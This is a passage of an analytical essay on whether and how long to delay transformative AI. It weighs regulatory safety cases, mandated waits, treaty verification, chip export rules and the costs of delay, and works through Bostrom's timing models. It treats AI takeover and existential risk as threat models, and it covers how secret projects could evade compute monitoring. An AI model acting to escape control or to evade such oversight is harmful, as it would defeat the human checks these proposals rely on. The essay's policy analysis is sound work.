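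A national government can require what companies fail to agree on. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about a system in which developers need a regulator to approve a *safety case* before they take the next step. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe. The regulator doesn't build any AI, and companies can keep competing without having to share their methods with one another. Aviation regulators already approve aircraft in a similar way. During its September pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admitted that nobody can yet make such documents as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

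In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but outlines a law that would require a short wait of this kind. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At 1.6 points a year, each wait is worth about 0.3–0.4 points. Waits for four successive generations would total 8 to 12 months, all of it late time, and the law would bind every domestic rival equally. If the new model could do safety research during the wait, and did ten months of human work in a month, each wait would add 20–30 months of human work.

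But the waits could delay transformative AI by less than their combined length, because developers could spend them gathering chips and preparing data, then build the next model faster than usual. Companies abroad wouldn't have to wait, so a few waits could also erase a lead of several months over them.

Any such law has to define which models count as much stronger, and companies disagree about how to measure that. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed shared limits on development based on perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Developers would stop at an agreed score until they reached a milestone in monitoring their models.

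Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that each company measures the score on its own private code, so the results aren't comparable. He also warned that a limit on the first stage would push companies to scale up reinforcement learning, possibly "a more dangerous path". Such a limit could miss large gains made after the first stage. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same score after that stage, but Anthropic's internal index of capability rates them 127 and 142.5. If developers responded to a limit as Kaplan expects, a year under it would delay transformative AI by much less than a year.

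### Stopping across borders

The United States and China could each prefer to wait to build superintelligence for as long as they expect the other to, even with no regulator above them. In an example Carlsmith gives, the chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing to build it first therefore lowers the risk by ten points if the rival is also rushing, but raises it by forty points if the rival is waiting. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe the race, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. The incentive to wait disappears if either government thinks the danger is imaginary, or cares more about winning than about the extra forty points of risk.

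Each side also needs to know that the other is waiting. Large data centres are hard to hide, and a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so inspectors could track most computing power. Better algorithms are much easier to hide. Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader that had stopped in a little over two years. A project with 1% would need about four and a half years.

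If AI sped up the secret project's research 1.7-fold, as Lifland and colleagues inferred for Anthropic, those times would fall to about 16 months and two and a half years. A ban on large experiments would lengthen them again. Governments could also lower the legal limit on computing power as algorithms improve, but if the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, they would have to cut the limit by about 65% every year to keep capabilities from rising. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could probably prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years. Preventing it for decades would be much harder, though the first few years are also the most valuable for alignment research.

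Safety researchers may have trouble using those years. A country that wants approval to build a stronger system has to show an international body why the system is safe, and some inspectors may pass its methods to a rival. The rival could then use them to speed up its secret projects, which would shorten the slowdown. Governments could avoid this by banning all frontier work, but safety researchers would then lose the new systems that make a late year so valuable. The years gained from a treaty that is easy to verify may therefore be less useful than those gained from one that permits some risky research.

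### The ten years in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this course but does not predict it.

According to one reader's summary, the plan's writers expect the treaty to collapse eventually, so they want alignment research to get as far ahead of general AI research as possible before then. When readers asked about even longer delays, one of the writers said the world could be better prepared in other ways after a few decades. Developers might have to prove their systems safe, the public might reason better about AI, and open-source lie detectors and privacy-preserving monitoring might be widespread.

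The main published criticism of the plan is that it does too little to stop research on algorithms. One critic thinks researchers will probably discover a learning method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that limits on giant data centres would not help once the method was public. One of the plan's writers replied that it does include significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. Another reader thought about 90% of this progress depends on large amounts of computing power, which would make a breakthrough in a small laboratory unlikely.

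Even a modest chance of such a breakthrough makes the later years less valuable. If a breakthrough has a 5% chance of ending the slowdown each year, the treaty has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, and the average delay falls from ten years to about 7.6.

The critic wants penalties for sharing new AI research. The plan favors openness, partly because outsiders can't judge a safety case if researchers aren't allowed to discuss it. The critic would also place Chinese researchers permanently in American laboratories and American researchers in Chinese ones. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then learn of any very efficient method, and each could use it secretly.

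Overhang is another problem, because the plan holds back algorithms while the world's supply of chips keeps growing. A discovery in 2038 could then run on far more hardware than the same discovery in 2030. One participant in the discussion would instead restrict computing power heavily and let algorithms improve as fast as the remaining chips allow. This participant thinks that alone might gain 15–30 years in many scenarios. Unused algorithms would still accumulate, but inspectors would have fewer chips to watch.

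People also disagree about how to use the time. One commenter thinks alignment may be so difficult that humanity should first use technology to make people more intelligent. A writer of the plan considered it almost impossible to raise the whole population's intelligence substantially in less than 30 years. Carlsmith, too, expects any method that relies on biological brains to take more than a decade. For someone who thinks enhancement must come first, one extra year is worth almost nothing and even ten may be too few, as with the 25-year research projects Soares describes.

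### Chip limits, slumps and wars

Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Chinese companies had been renting such chips abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

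That would be a large delay for Moonshot but not necessarily any delay for the world. If American companies are ahead and keep the same pace, transformative AI arrives on the same date. The rule gains time only if someone uses the wider lead to slow down. If the American lead over Chinese developers grew from four months to ten, for example, American companies could all pause for up to ten months without falling behind. If they don't pause, the rule mainly leaves Chinese safety researchers with less computing power and may make the Chinese government more determined to produce its own chips.

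In a slump, nearly everyone slows down without a treaty. But funding for safety research would probably fall too, especially if much of it comes from people who own shares in AI companies. If funding cuts halve the work people do during the extra year, the year's value falls from 1.6 points to about 0.85. Existing chips would still be there when investment returned, and researchers could have improved their algorithms cheaply in the meantime, so developers might quickly make up some of the lost time.

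A war could do even more to slow AI. The supply of the most advanced chips depends heavily on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, and a war that closed its factories would slow developers almost everywhere. But governments at war would probably direct the remaining chips towards weapons and share less safety research with one another. An extra year gained this way could easily raise the risk from AI.

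### How a pause can lose its gains

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several of them would reduce the value of the extra year or even make it negative.

If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would matter. In the earlier example where safety effort follows AI's visible progress, a year's pause now is worth 0.6 points and a pause just before arrival is worth 1.3. If the early pause lowers the chance of a late one from 60% to 40%, the expected loss is 0.26 points, over 40% of the early pause's value. A drop of 46 percentage points would cancel the benefit. An early pause could also give governments practice and make them more willing to pause again.

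Developers may evade the pause by moving to other countries or working in secret. Transformative AI is then delayed by less than the official length of the pause, and the first developers to build it may be the least careful. Even if the pause delayed transformative AI by some months, it could leave the world worse off because safety researchers would know less about the systems that mattered.

When delaying AI, a government might exempt national security work. AI development would then shift from companies to military programmes, which Bostrom expects to be more secretive, more focused on destructive uses, and perhaps less competent at alignment. Outside researchers would lose access to the strongest models, so even a long delay might give them little to study. Bostrom thinks an effective international ban without this exemption could avoid some of these problems, but the stronger enforcement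 it would need brings a risk of totalitarian control.

Finally, if chips and algorithms keep improving while large training runs are illegal, developers can advance unusually fast once the ban is lifted. Suppose they pause for twelve months now and later make up six of those months through faster progress just before transformative AI arrives. If late time is worth twice as much as early time, as Christiano guesses, the pause has no net benefit. If they make up only three months, half of the benefit remains. If they make up all twelve, transformative AI arrives on the original date, and the world has exchanged a late year for a less valuable early one.

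The jump can do harm even after a late pause. Researchers may have spent the year learning to control a model that developers then replace with a much stronger one, skipping the systems in between. Governments could reduce this risk by raising the limits in steps and requiring tests at each step, instead of lifting the ban all at once.

Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of these failures are. He favours moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, so the list isn't an argument against every pause.

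### The case for being able to stop

Carlsmith shares several of these worries and is most concerned that an international slowdown could concentrate power over AI in one project or one country. But Carlsmith thinks the opponents of restraint have to say what they would do if humanity could survive only by slowing down. If they admit that this could realistically happen and still reject restraint, Carlsmith says that in those scenarios "our plan is to die". Governments should therefore build the ability to stop AI development, then decide whether to use it as the evidence comes in.

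An invented example shows how much that ability could be worth. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the next system is so dangerous that a year's delay would reduce risk by twelve percentage points, and that otherwise the delay would reduce it by one point. A government that always waits a year reduces risk by 3.75 points on average. A government that waits only when the system is dangerous reduces it by three points on average, which is 80% as much, and waits only a quarter as often.

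That result requires tests that can tell the two cases apart. If the tests detect a dangerous system only half the time, the second government gains 1.5 points instead of three, and it would do better to wait every time if waiting had few downsides. METR's reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk, so current tests may be closer to detecting half of dangerous systems than all of them.

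Carlsmith thinks the many people who say governments will never agree to stop underestimate how far opinion could shift once AI visibly changes people's lives. He points out that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War. Such a shift would come late, when a year is worth most, but governments could act on it quickly only if they already knew where the chips were and had inspectors who could check them.

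Those preparations carry some of the dangers on Bostrom's list even if nobody orders a pause, because a future government could misuse a system that monitors every large data centre. Carlsmith suggests splitting the oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. An expiry date also makes a permanent ban less likely, although developers who know when a limit will end can stockpile chips for that day.

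## What a year of waiting costs

Even a delay that avoids every danger on Bostrom's list has drawbacks. During the extra year, some people die of diseases that AI might have cured, others stay poorer than they might have been, and the world remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

### Deaths and lost growth

*How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) puts the number of deaths in 2025 at 63 million, or about 173,000 a day. Bostrom uses a similar figure, 170,000 a day, to argue that never building superintelligence is also dangerous. Both figures include deaths from all causes, so they measure the harm of delay only if AI would eventually prevent nearly all of those deaths.

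Our World in Data's *Causes of Death* attributes about 75% of deaths in 2023 to non-communicable diseases, mainly heart disease (32% of all deaths) and cancer (18%), and about 14% to infections. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, which would prevent most of these deaths. But about five million children under five die each year, and vaccines, basic drugs and rehydration could already prevent many of those deaths. Preventing them depends more on delivering existing medicine than on inventing new treatments.

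New treatments also have to pass clinical trials and then spread around the world. The time this takes affects when the losses from a delay occur more than how large they are. Suppose AI eventually prevents half of all deaths, and that share rises evenly from zero over twenty years. If AI arrives a year later, the share is 2.5 percentage points lower in each of those twenty years. That adds up to half of one year's deaths, or about 32 million people. If the share takes only five years to reach half, the total is the same.

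The loss is smaller if ordinary medicine would find the same cures in the meantime, or if regulators use the extra year to make trials faster. It also shrinks as the chance that AI goes badly rises. At a 30% risk of catastrophe, the expected loss falls from 32 million to about 22 million. Nobody knows what share of deaths AI would eventually prevent, but if it is only a tenth, the expected loss falls to about 4 million.

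Lost growth is even harder to estimate. Suppose the world economy grows by 3% a year without transformative AI and by 10% with it. A year's delay then leaves output about 6% lower in every later year for as long as the faster growth lasts. If AI raises growth only to 4%, the loss is about 1%. A deliberate pause could also cause a recession, which Bostrom thinks might make people see the world as a fight over limited resources.

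Bostrom cites Hall and Jones (2007), who found that as people get richer, extra spending quickly becomes less valuable to them while extra years of life stay valuable. Slower growth therefore hurts poor people most, and delayed medical advances would probably hurt people in rich countries more than lost income would.

### State risk and transition risk

*State risk* is danger that accumulates as long as the world stays in its present condition, like the danger of nuclear war. *Transition risk* comes all at once with a particular event, such as the creation of superintelligence. McAleese applies Bostrom's distinction between the two to AI timelines in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* A delay gives researchers longer to reduce the transition risk from AI, but state risk accumulates while they work.

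McAleese guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research removes about one percentage point. For the risk added by waiting, he used Ord's estimates of existential risk per century: 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all other natural disasters. Together these come to about 0.003% a year, so a year's delay removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds. If these were the only other dangers, the world could wait a thousand years without accumulating much risk from them.

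New technologies make waiting riskier. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other dangers that people might create add up to about 8% a century, or nearly 0.09% a year if the risk is constant. That is still less than a tenth of McAleese's one point. But if alignment research reduces AI risk by only 0.1 points a year, these other risks almost cancel the benefit of waiting.

One argument for building superintelligence before other dangerous technologies is that an aligned superintelligence could help humanity survive them. If it comes last, people have to face all of them without its help. McAleese is wary of hurrying to build it first, because that leaves less time for alignment. He would prefer to slow the other technologies too.

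Once many people can make a dangerous pathogen, the danger continues every year until someone finds a defence. For the purpose of valuing a delay, engineered pandemics therefore behave like a state risk, although McAleese counts them as a transition risk that comes with the technology.

### Nuclear war and engineered pandemics

Ord's figures are one person's estimates, but several groups of forecasters have since estimated the same risks. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

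Williams and colleagues also report results from a 2022 tournament in which forecasters estimated the chance of nuclear weapons killing at least a tenth of humanity. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the tournament's forecasts for engineered pathogens. The table converts these forecasts, most of which run to 2100, into a constant annual risk.

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
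|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.007% | 0.001% |
| Engineered pathogens kill at least 10% of humanity | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogens cause extinction | 0.013% | 0.0001% |

Experts think nuclear war is about fifteen times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to cause extinction, and superforecasters think the gap is larger. Treating the chance of a nuclear catastrophe as the chance of extinction therefore greatly overstates the existential risk of waiting. The estimates are also rough. Superforecasters in the two surveys gave almost the same yearly risk for a war that kills 10 million people and one that kills more than 800 million. Experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of a hundred on the risk of extinction from engineered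 pathogens.

By the experts' figures, nuclear war and engineered pathogens together add about 0.02 percentage points of extinction risk a year. That is about one-eightieth of the 1.6 points that an extra year is worth if the safety field is growing by 25% annually. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity could also be existential if civilisation never recovered. Even if one in ten such catastrophes did permanent damage, this would add only about 0.015 points.

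The risk in a particular year may be far from the average. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* gave a 0.35% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022. In Williams and colleagues' survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and expected an invasion to roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe.

Governments can also make waiting safer. The experts thought six policies would together halve the nuclear risk. One is a secure communications network for the leaders of nuclear states. The experts put the chance of it being built at 15%, or 25% with $500 million of funding.

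Waiting adds these risks only if transformative AI would have removed them. McAleese assumes that an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to remove them. Forethought suggests that war between great powers may be especially likely just before superintelligence, because each side fears losing. If so, a delay before that period would mostly postpone it, while a delay during it could lengthen it.

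### AI that is dangerous but not yet transformative

AI can also raise the yearly risk before it becomes transformative. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The survey covered 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. Their forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

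*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attacks by lone attackers. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That would be terrible, but more people than that die of all causes every two hours. Most of the existential risk would come from much worse pathogens, which are harder to make and whose probability is harder to estimate.

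Other evidence covers a wider range of dangers but is less precise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if nothing changes. They judged that practical precautions would still leave five risks above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed a million people or cost $100 billion, so a purely financial loss could qualify. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an expert warning that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse, and describes the evidence on catastrophic risk as coming mainly from capability tests and expert judgement.

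Bostrom expects AI just short of AGI to raise death rates sooner than it lowers them, because new weapons, unlike new medicines, don't need clinical trials. Forethought weakly expects the spread of such AI to do more good than harm, since it could also improve biological defences and government decisions.

If Bostrom is right, a year of delay does more harm if it comes late than if it comes early. The experts put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% for an extra year before AI gains the dangerous biological abilities, and at 1.5% for an extra year afterwards. A late year may also do more for safety research, so both the benefit and the harm of a delay may rise as transformative AI approaches.

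### How the date changes the future that survives

Forethought finds that a future without AI takeover is worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if this happens by 2027, and 55–90% more than if it happens by 2045.

Two researchers, Mia and Will, each made the estimate by multiplying four probabilities: that a tiny group does not seize control, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that enough people with good values hold power, and that those people cooperate with others and don't commit to mistaken values too early. They assumed that almost all the value lies in futures close to the best possible. Someone who thinks a decent future is nearly as good would find much smaller differences between the dates.

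Mia's estimates show why a middle date might be best. If automation comes by 2027, Mia gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over other countries and China a 10% chance. If it comes by 2045, the chances are 35% and 50%. If China wins, Mia gives a roughly 50% chance that fewer than twenty people will control nearly all the world's resources. If the United States wins, that chance is 22% in 2027 and 7% in 2045, because slower progress and better preparation make a coup harder. Multiplying these probabilities gives the risk of extreme concentration of power, in percentage points.

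| AI research automated by | If the US wins | If China wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| 2035 | 5.5 | 15 | 20.5 |
| 2045 | 2.5 | 25 | 27.5 |

But concentration of power in this narrow sense explains little of the final result. Mia's estimate of the chance of avoiding it rises from 76% to 80% between 2027 and 2035, which makes the future about 5% more valuable. With Will's inputs, the increase is about 8%. Most of the gain comes from the two probabilities about values and cooperation. Authoritarian rule and control by a hundred people instead of twenty also affect these probabilities, but Mia calls the numbers for both probabilities "illegible guesses".

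They also disagree about why the future gets worse after 2035. Mia mainly expects more mistakes about values and cooperation, while Will mainly expects people with worse values to hold power. Their similar totals therefore support each other less than they seem to. The note also contains an arithmetic error. Mia's inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, so the top of the 55–90% range should be about 75%.

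These estimates are rough, but the loss they imply could matter more than any other downside of waiting. By these estimates, the value of the future falls by about 5% a year between 2035 and 2045. If humanity has a 70% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, losing 5% of the value of surviving is as bad as adding 3.5 percentage points of takeover risk. That is more than twice the 1.6 points gained from a year of safety work. Before 2035, the same estimates make an extra year worth two to four points more than its effect on risk alone.

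A deliberate delay might not have these effects, because the worlds Forethought compares differ in more than when transformative AI arrives. China could gain ground much faster than in the estimates if the United States paused alone, but would not necessarily gain any if both countries paused together.

### Whose lives count

Comparing a year of ordinary deaths with a percentage point of extinction risk requires deciding whose lives count. On an *impersonal* view, everyone who might ever live counts, while on a *person-affecting* view, only people who exist now count.

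Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that, from an impersonal point of view, reducing existential risk matters far more than hurrying. The group of galaxies around ours contains about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

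On this view, the deaths during a year's wait hardly affect the decision. State risk and the effects Forethought estimates still count in full, because they change how likely humanity is to have a long future and how good that future would be.

The person-affecting comparison is much closer. With 8.2 billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk means 82 million expected deaths, compared with the 63 million people who die in a year. If aligned AI would give everyone a very long life, a year's delay is about as bad as 0.8 points of extinction risk. Bostrom's 2026 paper assumes such lives, with an average of 1,400 years remaining instead of 40. If AI would add only twenty years to each life, people who die during the wait lose twenty years each, while in an extinction everyone loses about sixty. The delay is then about as bad as 0.3 points of extinction risk.

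| View | Fall in extinction risk that makes up for a year's delay, in points |
|---|---|
| Impersonal, future of a billion years | 0.0000001 |
| Impersonal, future of a million years | 0.0001 |
| Impersonal, value discounted by 1% a year | 1 |
| Person-affecting, AI adds twenty years of life | 0.3 |
| Person-affecting, AI gives very long lives | 0.8 |

These figures leave out state risk and lost growth. The person-affecting figures also assume that AI goes well, and would fall in proportion to the chance that it doesn't.

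The impersonal conclusion holds even for a much shorter future. If humanity never leaves Earth but lasts another million years, reducing risk by one percentage point is still worth a 10,000-year delay. But a modest discount rate overturns this conclusion. If people value each year 1% less than the one before, delaying by a year loses as much value as adding a percentage point of risk. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting because it gives suffering less weight just for happening later.

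Another objection is that people who never exist can't be harmed, so nobody loses anything when a galaxy stays empty. Using such enormous numbers also raises a practical worry. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom recalls a later calculation by Bostrom in which cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Haggstrom was "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking this literally, because it could seem to justify terrible acts for a tiny gain in safety.

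Haggstrom is just as critical of the person-affecting argument for hurrying. The argument leaves out future generations, which many people care about, and most people would probably refuse a large risk of dying soon in exchange for a chance at a thousand years of life. One critic points out that Bostrom's simplest model would also justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average lifespan would rise from 40 years to 42. And if only people alive today count, the roughly 130 million babies born during a year's delay would be left out of the decision to delay but would count a year later.

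Bostrom presents the person-affecting analysis as a partial answer. In a preface to the 2026 paper, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that other important factors would affect the best date.

People who accept a person-affecting view can still disagree about how much harm a delay does. Giving extra weight to the interests of the old, the sick and the poor makes delay worse, because they have the least to lose from an early launch and are the most likely to die while waiting. Delay does less harm if life beyond about seventy adds little value, since most people who die during the wait have already had most of what matters. Bostrom rejects that premise, partly because of a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

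Haggstrom's main demand is that at least a solid majority of the world's population consent before anyone builds superintelligence. This would protect people from a risk they never accepted, but a long wait for consent would also harm those who would rather take the risk and will die before the vote.

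## Models of how long it is worth waiting

Several researchers have built models that weigh the safety gained by waiting against its costs and calculate when waiting stops being worthwhile.

### The simplest rule

Bostrom credits a minimal timing model to Binder (2021). The model assumes that an aligned superintelligence ends all other existential risk, that a misaligned one causes extinction, and that only the chance of a good outcome matters.

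Let P(t) be the chance that a superintelligence launched at time t is safe, and let h be the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first. Humanity survives until t with probability e^(−ht), so the overall chance of success is

W(t) = e^(−ht) × P(t).

This keeps rising as long as P′(t)/P(t) is greater than h, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the proportional yearly rise in the chance of a safe outcome exceeds the yearly background hazard.

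Suppose the risk from AI is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year raises the chance of a safe outcome from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%. If the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.2% a year, waiting that year is clearly worthwhile. The gains shrink as less risk remains, but they stay above 0.2% for about 23 years, by which time the risk from AI is under 2%. If the chance of extinction from other causes is instead 0.02% a year, roughly what surveyed experts' estimates for nuclear war and engineered pandemics imply, the wait extends to about 44 years.

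By contrast, a person with 40 years left who cares only about living to see the benefits has almost no reason to wait. Their chance of dying each year is roughly 2.5%, if it is constant, and the first year's gain only matches this.

Waiting forever is never the best choice under this rule if the background hazard is constant. Something would eventually destroy humanity, so launching with even a small chance of safety is better than never launching.

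### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive will die without some medical breakthrough. The first model in the paper allows only two choices, launching immediately or never launching. People have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it goes well. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

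(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97%. If life afterwards is also twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only twenty years to each life and doesn't improve its quality, the threshold falls to 33%.

The 97% figure has attracted a lot of criticism, partly because it looks like a level of risk that Bostrom would accept. Bostrom replied that it is only the level of risk below which life expectancy rises under these assumptions. It also leaves out the option of waiting a few years, which can be far better than either choice. If the risk were 95% and safety work halved it every year, the best wait under the next model would be almost five years.

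### How long to wait

In that model, expected remaining life after a launch at time t is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first part is the number of years people live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years of life that follow. The yearly death rates before and after the launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. Today's risk is p₀, and it shrinks at a continuous rate r, which is about 0.105 when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

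Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk is already lower than p*, waiting reduces life expectancy. The table gives some of the delays that result from Bostrom's model. The paper prints 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but a reader who rebuilt the model pointed out that the paper's formula gives 31.4.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
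|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. With progress of 1% a year, p* is 69%, because waiting gains so little that even a very risky launch is better than dying of old age. With progress of 90% a year, p* is only 1%, but the risk falls to that level within about two years. The longest waits come at intermediate rates, which are fast enough to make waiting worthwhile but too slow to bring the risk down to p* quickly.

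By the same formula, when the risk is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. At 40%, the required reduction is about 1.4 points, because people who die before the launch lose a smaller chance of a long life. In a field growing by 25% annually, an extra year lowers the risk by 1.6 points, which would justify waiting only while the risk is above about a third.

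### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three features to the model one at a time. The first is a discount rate of 3% a year. The second is an assumption that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. The third is risk aversion, so that adding ten years to a short life is worth more than adding ten to a very long one. The table shows two cases in which safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

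| Version of the model | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| With discounting and better lives | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| With risk aversion as well | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait in the second row because most of the gain from launching is years of life centuries away, which count for little once discounted. But if life after the launch is much better than life now, discounting shortens the wait, because an impatient person wants the improvement to begin soon.

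Even if launching brought an unlimited improvement in the quality of life, an immediate launch would make sense only at a risk of 34% or less, assuming 3% discounting and 10% yearly safety progress. At higher risks, waiting is better because the chance of reaching that life rises faster through safety work than its value falls through death and discounting.

Risk aversion makes less difference than one might expect. In the last row, the risk at launch is still 18% in the first case and 21% in the second.

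### Before and after the system exists

The model so far assumes a constant rate of safety progress. Bostrom next separates the time before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He assumes that researchers remove 5% or 10% of the remaining risk each year before AGI exists. Once they have AGI to study and to help them, the assumed annual rate is 70% for 3.6 months, 25% for the following year, 5% or 10% for five more years, and 2% after that.

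At these rates, a few months of delay once AGI exists reduce risk as much as several years of delay earlier on. If the risk is 50% when AGI first exists, the first 3.6 months of the pause lower it to 35%, and the next year lowers it to 26%. Earlier delay would take seven years to remove the same share of the risk as those 3.6 months if each year removes 5%, or about three and a half years if each removes 10%.

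The next table shows the best length of pause once AGI exists, using the scenarios with 10% progress in both the first phase and the slower years of the pause. The risk shown is today's, so in the last row two decades of work have already reduced it by the time the pause begins.

| Time until AGI exists | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It exists now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
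| 5 years | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 10 years | None | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | None | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

Many of the answers are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because Bostrom assumes that progress slows at those points. The table is better evidence for a pause of some length than for any particular length.

Lower ordinary death rates make a longer pause attractive. If, when AGI first existed, medicine reduced mortality to the level of healthy 20-year-olds, the 1.3-year pause in the second row would grow to 6.1 years. Doubling the death rate instead would leave the pause at 1.3 years.

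Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten the first phase. In the case with five years to go and a 20% risk, the best plan is then to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years. The launch comes four years earlier than it would after five ordinary years and a 3.6-month pause. This is the basis for the paper's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

But the risk at launch is then 10.5% instead of 8.2%. Someone who counts only the lives of existing people may accept the extra 2.3 percentage points to avoid four more years of deaths. Anyone mainly concerned with humanity's survival should refuse, because the pause would have been just as productive after five years of early work. Early years can therefore be worth having even if each is worth much less than a late one.

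The plan also depends on being able to pause before launch. If rivals or investors prevent the pause, the hurried launch carries a risk of 20%, compared with 11.8% for a launch after five ordinary years with no pause.

### Tests that change the date

If the launch date is fixed, people can't use what they learn while they wait to change it. In Bostrom's last model, the risk from the new AGI is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Researchers test the system each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, and the chance that it fails the test equals its current risk.

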